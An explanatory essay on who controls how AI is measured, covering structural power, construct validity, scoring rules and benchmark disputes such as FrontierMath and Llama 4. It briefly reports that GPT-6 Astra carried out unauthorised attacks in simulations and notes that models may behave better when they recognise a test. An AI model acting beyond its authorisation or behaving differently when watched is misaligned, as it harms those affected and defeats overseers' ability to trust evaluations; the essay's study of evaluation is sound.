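# Who decides how AI is measured, and what power that gives them

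## What does it mean to control how AI is measured?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers give the system tasks, record its answers or actions, and score them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare many systems on the same questions. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) describes several, including Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which tests general knowledge. People use the two words loosely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from an international network of government testing institutes, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark.

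Most of the evaluations in that guide are capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task. Safety tests include propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way, separately from how well it can do so. They also include safeguard tests, which measure whether the developer's protections, such as a trained refusal to help with a crime, hold up against someone trying to get round them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for skill and conduct. UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the model broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. In separate simulations, UK AISI found that the model carried out attacks nobody had authorised more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

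Developers and governments also use capability tests as evidence of safety, which blurs the line between capability and safety. They reason that a model that cannot mount a cyberattack is harmless in that respect. This inference is weaker than it looks, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

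### Who does the testing

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, tests general abilities as well as dual-use abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). Its British counterpart, UK AISI, studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network") brings together the institutes of nine countries and the European Union to work on shared testing methods. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose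 AI models.

Private evaluators, such as the security firm Irregular, are separate from the companies whose models they test. Benchmark makers are mostly university laboratories, industry consortia and single organisations. Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a few of these makers produce most of the benchmarks used in serious comparisons of leading models, and that most are tied to the systems they evaluate through employment, funding or access.

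### Structural power

Few of these bodies can order anyone to do anything, but they may still have what Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called structural power. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished it from relational power, the power of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Her example of relational power is Germany in 1940, which made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done", in a passage reproduced in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Its holder does not need to threaten anyone. Strange's example is Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where small insurers pass large risks on to big ones, and anyone who needs cover has to go along with that way of doing things.

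Strange found structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. In the security structure, power belongs to those who can protect or threaten others. In production, it belongs to those who decide what people make and how, and in finance to those who control credit. In the knowledge structure, power depends on who discovers things, who stores what they find, and who passes it to whom on what terms. She drew the four structures as the faces of a pyramid, where each supports the other three and none always dominates.

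Authority over measurement belongs on the knowledge face for two reasons. First, power there rests mostly on consent. The medieval Church could discipline kings because they believed it knew the way to salvation, and a test institute has authority only while others believe it knows how to measure what they care about. A hospital buying an AI system, or a minister deciding whether to restrict one, cannot tell how dangerous it is by looking, so they accept someone else's score and someone else's decision about what "dangerous" means. Second, power over knowledge also works by exclusion. A tester can withhold the questions, the records of what the model did, or the score.

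Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, call the knowledge structure the least articulated of Strange's four structures, though they think it the most consequential and argue that it now runs through the other three. They also report the political economist Carla Norrlöf's complaint that Strange never convincingly explained how the structures interact. That gap matters for AI tests because they need chips, money and legal backing as well as expertise.

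### Seven powers over one test

Control over a measurement consists of seven powers, rarely all held by one body: naming the quality to be measured, designing the test, granting access to the model, setting the pass mark, accrediting the testers, publishing the result and retiring the test.

In an invented case, a ministry wants to know whether a new model, Model X, could attack a water company without human help. It asks a government institute for a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit one after another. The range, called Sluice, has 40 steps between first entry and control of the pumps. Model X gains control of the pumps in 3 out of 10 attempts. Under the institute's rule, one success is enough for a rating of "high risk", so it reports that rating. Somebody could have changed that report, or what it was worth, at each of seven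 points.

The ministry chose unaided attack as the quality to measure. If it had instead asked how often the model attacks without instructions, Model X would have been rated "not high risk" before anyone wrote a task, because it never does so. (Whether Sluice measures the quality it is meant to, its construct validity, is a separate problem.) *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls the ministry's kind of power framework authority, which means deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. The paper distinguishes this from content authority, which means supplying tasks within a framework that others have set. In a 2025 joint exercise of the Network, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but other institutes had fixed the harm categories and the scoring.

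Suppose the institute hired a private firm to build Sluice, and the firm decided that nobody would guard the network. If the firm had included defenders who lock out an intruder at the first alarm, Model X would have got no further than step 12. Design choices like this affect real results too. GPT-6 Astra solved UK AISI's range every time it completed a run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved only 39% of the "Hard" challenges in another test and none of the "Elite" ones. Irregular's tasks involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while UK AISI's range was a simulated network with no active defenders. Both results can be right, but a minister who saw only one would get a very different picture of the model from a minister who saw only the other.

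The developer controls access to a model as long as it keeps the model's files private. Only the developer can provide Model X with its safeguards switched off. With them on, the model refuses at step 1 and scores zero, which shows that the safeguards work but doesn't measure the model's skill. For that reason, AISI ran its own test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warned that the results do not describe the public versions. Access also includes computing time. AISI has shown that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a low limit could stop Model X before it reaches the pumps, even if the test itself didn't change. A developer that lets people download its model gives up most of this power.

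The result also depends on the pass mark. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts is "high risk" if one success is enough, but not if the rule requires a majority. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI fairly called it the first model to solve the range, but it would have failed under a majority rule.

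Companies mostly set their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define the capability levels that trigger stronger protections, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. They can also revise them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that leaves some thresholds to "a future iteration of this policy". Legislators have tended to use other criteria. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a criterion that requires no test of the model's abilities. A model could therefore cross the legal threshold and still fail a capability test, or the other way round.

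If a university team also runs Sluice but prompts the model badly and gets 0 out of 10, someone has to decide whose result counts. In older fields, an accreditation body inspects laboratories and certifies the competent ones. For AI, Adan and colleagues cite surveys showing that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, which leaves the choice to whoever grants access or reads the report. If the ministry recognises only the university's result, Model X is "not high risk". NAAIMES advises outside testers on how to draw out a model's real abilities. Following that advice is optional for now, but a government could make similar advice an entry requirement for testers.

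Whoever controls publication also decides what people learn about the verdict. A minister can withhold the report on Model X, or emphasize the seven failed attempts. The US government used this power in June 2026, when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But in July AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so either the ban had exceptions or a foreign partner could publish what CAISI could not.

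Retirement is the power that people notice least. A year on, every new model takes the pumps in every run, and Sluice no longer separates them. Esposito and Zhang express the decay in a formula for how well a test item distinguishes between models:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

Here *θ* is the difficulty of the item and *c* the capability of the best current models. The function *φ* is largest when the two are equal and shrinks as they diverge, so an item is most useful when the best models find it neither trivial nor hopeless. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for instance because it leaked into training data; at 1 the item is worthless. The formula explains why tests lose their usefulness, but the owner still decides when to replace one. If the owner keeps Sluice, every model gets the "high risk" label, which then stops meaning much. If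 the owner replaces it with a far harder range, the successor to Model X may fail and be labelled "not high risk", although it is more dangerous than Model X. Owners also misjudge how long a test will last. UK AISI built Zero Energy after models had beaten its earlier range. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that UK AISI expected the new range to hold "for a lot longer".

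### Do tests hold power or only record it?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that the test itself gives no one power. The developer controls access because it owns the model. The minister can suppress the report because the institute works for the ministry, and the EU's threshold is binding because courts will enforce it. On this reading, all seven powers come from ownership, money and law.

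In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that all four of Strange's structures, including knowledge, increasingly depend on computing capacity as their material base, and that very few firms control that capacity, with one Taiwanese company making more than 90% of the most advanced chips. Adan and colleagues found support for this in twelve evaluation projects in Africa, where evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. They are cautious about how much this proves, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. CAISI's record is also consistent with this argument. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new head four days into the job, and Transformer concludes that American vetting of models has little influence over real outcomes.

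Wealth and hardware alone do not determine who gets to measure AI. One study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet African institutions had no part in designing the study. A South African team with no external funding designed, ran and published its own benchmark using its university's hardware and some rented computing. Canada, a rich country, has no documented record of running models in any of the Network's three published joint exercises, which puts it in much the same position as Kenya. These cases cannot show that measuring AI brings influence. Of the twelve projects, five benchmarked capabilities, and none of those five documents access to a proprietary model before its release, so whatever they found out about such models came after the developers had decided to release them.

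There is good evidence that governments think AI measurement is worth controlling, though that only weakly suggests they are right. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar testing bodies, and NIST lists US dominance of international AI standards among CAISI's aims.

Cases where the test changed but the chips, the money and the law did not would help tell the two views apart. If a new pass mark for Sluice changed what companies released or what water companies bought, the measurement had an effect of its own. The sceptic has the better explanation if everyone carried on as before. How a powerful party responds to a verdict that hurts it is stronger evidence, because it can ignore the result, cut off access or replace the tester instead of complying. It would also count against the sceptic if a body with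 little money and no legal authority got stronger parties to accept its numbers, and kept doing so after its original backers had lost interest.

The comparison is harder when a law relies on the measurement. Suppose a statute requires a licence for any "high risk" model and uses Sluice to identify those models. The statute sets the penalty, but whoever sets Sluice's pass mark decides which companies face it. If the companies then lobby over the pass mark and leave the statute alone, they evidently believe that whoever sets the mark holds some of the power, though a sceptic would credit all of it to the legislature.

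## What makes an AI measurement valid?

The ministry wants to know whether Model X could attack a real water company, but Sluice only records how often the model reaches simulated pumps. Construct validity is how well a test measures what people use it to measure. Sluice's construct validity is high if models that reach the simulated pumps could also reach real ones, and very low if they succeed because of a quirk in the simulation.

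Psychologists developed this idea of validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" are just as hard to observe. An engineer can check a thermometer against freezing water, but a reasoning score has no such fixed point, so testers need an argument that the score reflects reasoning.

### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that splits measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what to observe and how to combine the observations. The instrument is the means of observing, such as the questions, the instructions to human raters and the scoring rule. The measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

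The background concept of mathematical ability, for example, covers a child's arithmetic, an engineer's rough estimate, a proof, and a sense of which problems are worth working on. Education researchers still disagree about what mathematical reasoning is.

Before a concept such as mathematical ability can be measured, somebody has to choose a definition of it. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, started from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath started from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well by the first definition and badly by the second. The definition also has to specify whether the steps count as well as the answer. If a model reaches correct answers through faulty steps, an accountant who only needs the total may not mind, but a mathematician who needs the proof will. More test results won't settle their disagreement, because they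 already agree about what the model did.

Once testers have defined an ability, they need an instrument to measure it. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school word problems, and a model gets credit when its short answer exactly matches the correct one. Its makers gave their own model a calculator, and if other testers don't, their scores aren't comparable. Testers can measure how much difference the calculator makes, but whether to allow one depends on whether arithmetic is part of the ability they defined. The choice of problems also matters. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles large ones.

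Finally, testers run the instrument and check the measurements it produces. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this check. Two rest largely on judgement: whether the test looks reasonable, and whether its content covers the definition. Four need data. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent validity), diverge from scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity), fit what people already know about the quality, and predict things outside the test (predictive validity). The seventh is how using the measurement affects people.

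Mathematics benchmarks have failed some of these checks. Researchers found that some scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning in general. The validity of a score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

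According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then implicit in the scoring code and the instructions to raters, where a policymaker or a patient can hardly object to it. In the ministry's case, the power to define the quality would pass to whoever wrote Sluice, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### What the reviews found

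Bean and colleagues checked how well benchmark makers handle these steps. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing for those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. After screening by keyword, by a language model and by 29 experts, 445 papers remained. About 78% of them defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of the others could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

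These percentages are rough. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single-turn tasks, in which the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. A model could refuse every dangerous request on such a test and still give in to a user who keeps asking. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. The review found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only known dangers, and that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify their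 scale. Yu and colleagues present their counts as trends rather than exact figures.

They also show how far a refusal rate can be from a risk. Their suggested correction takes into account how often people make each kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In the paper's source of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% and sexual ones 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 conversations and about 9 unrefused sexual requests per 1,000, roughly an 800-fold gap. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs. This correction still counts both kinds of failure as equally bad,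 which hardly anyone would agree with.

Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on written scenarios about American teenagers and suicide attempts, without involving any real teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "good" answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on several assumed inputs, but better inputs could not settle whether to compare chatbots by failure rate or by total harm. A parent choosing a chatbot would consider the two about equally safe, while a health ministry has good reason to worry more about the one with more users.

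### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Two tests of the same quality should rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank models alike. It dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the quality each was supposed to measure.

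Capability tests mostly agreed with one another, but safety tests often didn't. Among tests for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer who consulted two "bias" tests could get opposite recommendations. Desai and colleagues don't blame the tests, since "bias" may cover several separate things. If so, the problem is at the second level of the framework, where the makers chose different definitions but kept the same name.

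The scoring method also affected the result. Tests that used another AI model as the judge tended to agree with each other even when they covered different subjects. Once the analysis separated these tests from the others, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement.

BBQ, a popular bias test, may largely measure reasoning ability. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. It is also often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a developer could report progress on bias after improving only its model's reasoning.

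### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Testers who agree on the definition and the questions still have to decide what a wrong answer costs. In an invented set of 100 factual questions, two models may answer or decline:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 |

A leads on accuracy and B leads on right minus wrong. More generally, let *k* be the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the value of a right one. A then scores 60 − 24*k* and B scores 50 − 2*k*, so they tie when *k* is 10/22, or about 0.45. A pub quiz player loses nothing for a wrong guess, so A is the better partner. A pharmacist checking doses would put *k* far above 1 and choose B. The 100 answers are the same in both cases and contain no information about the right value of *k*.

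The same reversal happens with real models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes several scores from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer. As of 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on right answers minus wrong ones, with 54 to Fable's 46. These scores imply that Fable gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and Carbon about 5, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right one does good.

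A third model leads on a third score, the "hallucination rate," which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among the models on the page, at 4%. In an earlier version of the table, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B was first with 1%. A model that declined every question would get the best possible rate, 0%.

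Scoring rules also differ in whether they give credit for partly correct work. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, so a model that narrowly missed every task would score zero. The best score in early September was 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the rule. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual tasks, such as counting the shapes in a picture, on which three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time, solved 3.5%.

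### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Disputes over artificial general intelligence (AGI) start at the second level, because people who use the term have never agreed on a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the common claim that current systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check that claim against five families of definition and a sixth position that rejects the question.

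| What counts as general intelligence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Beating people at a set of cognitive tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Reaching a given level of both skill and breadth | No: "Emerging", the first level |
| Matching an educated adult across all the main mental abilities | No: serious gaps, notably in long-term memory |
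| Learning new skills efficiently | No: 24% for the best 2025 contest entry on puzzles that people find easy |
| No single definition is possible or desirable | Declines to judge |

Only the first definition could certify the claim, and it also lets the claimant choose the tasks. Much of the claim's persuasiveness comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests the demanding standard in the fourth row, a match across the board, even though the claim requires only a win on many separate tasks.

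Part of the table is now out of date. The puzzles in the fifth row came from the ARC-AGI benchmark series, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3. It also quotes a finding that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of that version's levels. Anyone who accepted the series as the test of general intelligence in 2025 now has a strong reason to change their verdict. But someone who prefers the fourth definition can still ask about long-term memory, and someone who prefers the second can still ask about jobs.

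Defenders of the original claim reply that the strict definitions require too much, and that a system which does most of an educated adult's paid work shouldn't also need an adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but treats it as a dispute over which definition should have authority, and thinks its supporters should say so openly. His own verdicts also need some caution, because he chose the definitions and scored them alone, and nobody has repeated the exercise yet.

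### Imperfect tests can still be useful

Many practitioners would accept that the tests are flawed but not worry much about it, because better models do get better scores and people who rely on the scores mostly choose well. They would add that employers still learned something from old school exams, which also had vague definitions and arbitrary pass marks.

The best evidence that capability benchmarks measure something real comes from Desai and colleagues, whose findings look bad for safety tests. The capability benchmarks they studied ranked models in much the same order, even across different subjects, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. If a dozen imperfect tests built by different people agree, the result probably isn't an accident of any one of them. On AA-Omniscience, results on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, so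 models had gained little from any chance to see the public ones beforehand. An index from the research group Epoch AI rises from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 133 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. This fits with the index tracking real progress, though the ranges around the two figures overlap slightly.

Agreement between capability tests suggests that they measure some general ability, but a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may then be nearly the same measurement under two names. Tests can also agree with each other without predicting anything outside them, for example if they all reward skill at taking tests. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare scores with what happens when people use the models. Such comparisons are uncommon. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

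Wallach and colleagues reply to the practitioners that tests that "kind of work" are no longer enough now that people use AI in so many real settings. They argue that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. On present evidence, a capability ranking is probably good enough for a firm choosing between two general assistants. A regulator has a much weaker case for granting or refusing licences based on a safety score, because another test labelled "safety" might well rank the models differently.

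## How do AI companies and benchmark makers gain influence from tests?

A benchmark brings little influence until researchers, buyers and journalists start to treat its scores as the mark of progress. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a general-knowledge test, gained and lost that status in about five years. The best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, presumably because the scores stopped improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

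*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how a record score on a test that is in favour brings whoever achieves it praise, downloads, citations and trust. Other researchers then work on the tasks that the test rewards, because that work gets noticed. Some developers also tune their models to the test. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, observers suspected developers of choosing training examples that closely resembled the test problems. OpenAI later published evidence that leading models' training data had overlapped with the benchmark, and explained why it had stopped using one version of it.

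Competing at this level takes computing power, data and engineers, so fewer groups can afford to enter as models get more expensive. The leading groups can also pay for the next test. Branford and Kraft give no figure for the money or staff that a leading score attracts, so it's unclear how much success on one test contributes to success on the next.

### Calling a test a standard

A score brings standing only if people outside the field accept the test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments get this acceptance partly by talking about evaluations as if they were standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts draw up and a recognised body usually approves. For bicycle helmets, a committee agrees how much of an impact a helmet must absorb, and laboratories then test helmets against that figure.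 With AI, somebody releases a test, and people use it in place of an agreed requirement.

Abdu and Jacobs have good evidence that people talk this way. In June 2025 the US government gave CAISI, an institute whose main work is evaluation, a new name that includes the word "standards". The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and has warned that a Chinese-led system of benchmarks could disadvantage American firms. OpenAI cites "industry-wide standards to protect children" in support of its claim to lead the way in safety.

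Another of their examples fits less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry experts at the centre. But in the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money for measurement and says AI tests are not yet as good as the older ones. He is unlikely to have said this if he wanted to pass off evaluations as finished standards.

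We can also only infer how much the language matters. Abdu and Jacobs show what companies and officials said, but they don't show that any legislator trusted a test more because of the word "standard". Comparing how officials treat the same score when it is labeled a "company test" and when it is labeled a "standard" would test this more directly.

Real standards don't always rest on broad agreement either. Since about the 1980s, small groups of private firms have written some standards faster by leaving out other interested parties, and large companies have sometimes backed complicated standards that keep rivals out of a market. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge this history and don't think making evaluations more like standards would settle the political questions. They want people affected by AI and experts in the relevant harms to agree on the goals before testing begins.

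### FrontierMath and Llama 4

The company that commissions a test can have an advantage on it even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored around 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had kept this quiet until the announcement. Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

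Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI was holding back to check the results.

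The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI may have used much more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December. Epoch AI has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark.

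OpenAI paid for the test, could see most of the answers and chose when to announce a score. Readers didn't know about the payment or the access. If they had, they could have discounted the score or waited for someone else's. These documented facts support a narrower complaint than Branford and Kraft's claim that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had chosen to test an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version people could download was a different model, and it later ranked 32nd.

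Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customised. In a January 2026 interview that Branford and Kraft quote, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both accounts could be true, because a company can pick the best model for each test without training any model on the questions.

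LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in the people involved and sidelined their group. If so, the high ranking did the team more harm than good. Outsiders caught the problem within days because they could download the public model and compare it with the one on the leaderboard. With o3, they had to wait about four months for a model they could test.

### Harm without a culprit

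Branford and Kraft's main argument doesn't depend on misconduct. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, well-meant behaviour can add up to injustice when it routinely benefits some groups at the expense of others. A researcher picks a popular benchmark because reviewers recognise it, and a journalist reports the leaderboard because readers understand it. These choices make it harder for someone working on a language the benchmark doesn't cover to get noticed.

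They find four of Young's five forms of oppression in benchmarking, and leave out violence. Exploitation means some people's work mainly benefits others, as when volunteers' votes on a site like LMArena help companies improve their products. Marginalisation means shutting people out, for example when a laboratory can't afford the computing power to compete. Powerlessness means taking part without a say in the rules. Cultural imperialism means treating one group's outlook as everyone's. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and two colleagues found that several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. They also found that elite Western institutions had made most of the popular datasets.

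The study documents the skew in the datasets, and Branford and Kraft infer that it spreads to the models, because a company training for high scores has little reason to pay for data about regions the test leaves out. Their account of the incentive is reasonable, but they don't measure how companies changed their training data in response to particular benchmarks. It's even harder to know which neglected research would have flourished under different tests.

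Branford and Kraft call the harm avoidable, even though nobody needs to intend it. They take the term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, who uses it for injustices that powerful people could end but don't, such as homelessness in rich countries. There is some evidence that AI companies have the power to end this harm, since they stopped reporting MMLU scores and OpenAI gave up a version of SWE-bench. But a company loses little by dropping a test that is no longer useful. It would lose much more by giving up a test it still wins while its rivals go on advertising their scores, and the paper has no example of a company doing so.

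A critic could also say that losing a competition isn't oppression, especially for a well-paid researcher who is free to publish another benchmark. Branford and Kraft accept that such researchers have some power, but reply that hardly anyone can get the field to adopt a benchmark, even though anyone can publish one. This supports the complaint about influence better than it supports the word "oppression", which groups a researcher's missed recognition with far worse treatment.

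Mathematicians, who have more prestige than most of the groups in that argument, have also objected. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

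Solved problems were presumably a better proxy when people did the solving, because they usually had to develop ideas that others could learn from. A machine can produce a correct proof that teaches its readers much less. The medallists were therefore disputing what a solved problem measures, not the companies' results.

The declaration seems to have had little effect on how companies present their progress. In November OpenAI was still citing "groundbreaking results in mathematics" as a sign of what its models could do. Mathematicians can refuse to write new problems for a benchmark like FrontierMath, but they can't withdraw problems that are already well known.

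### Why companies have a reason to shape tests

Esposito and Zhang explain the problem through economic incentives. A good benchmark helps regulators, buyers and rival researchers who never paid for it, so the funder gets only part of its value. Suppose a test maker could make four successive improvements that cost $1 million each and are worth $5 million, $3 million, $1.5 million and $0.8 million to society. The first three are worth more to society than they cost. But a maker who captures 40% of the value would earn $2 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million from them, and so would make only the first two.

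Companies have a second incentive, which is to make a test favour their own products. Esposito and Zhang write the weight of a test item, *ω*, as

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\, \ell_i\, a_{ij}$$

Here *ω*<sup>0</sup> is the weight that item *j* would have had without interference, *ℓ* is the effort that company *i* puts into influencing the test, *λ* is how easily the test's makers give way, and *a* is whether the item favours that company. In a hypothetical test that is half coding and half law, Model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on law, and Model B scores 65 and 77. B wins by 71 to 70. If A's maker gets the weight of coding raised from 50% to 60%, A wins by 72 to 69.8 with no change to either model. Esposito and Zhang think that in practice companies are more likely to influence which items go into the test than to alter the weights.

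The equation shows that companies have a motive, and that it grows as more depends on the score, but not how often they act on it. FrontierMath and Llama 4 aren't clear examples of companies doing so, since nobody has shown that OpenAI steered the choice of problems, and Meta changed the model it submitted rather than the test.

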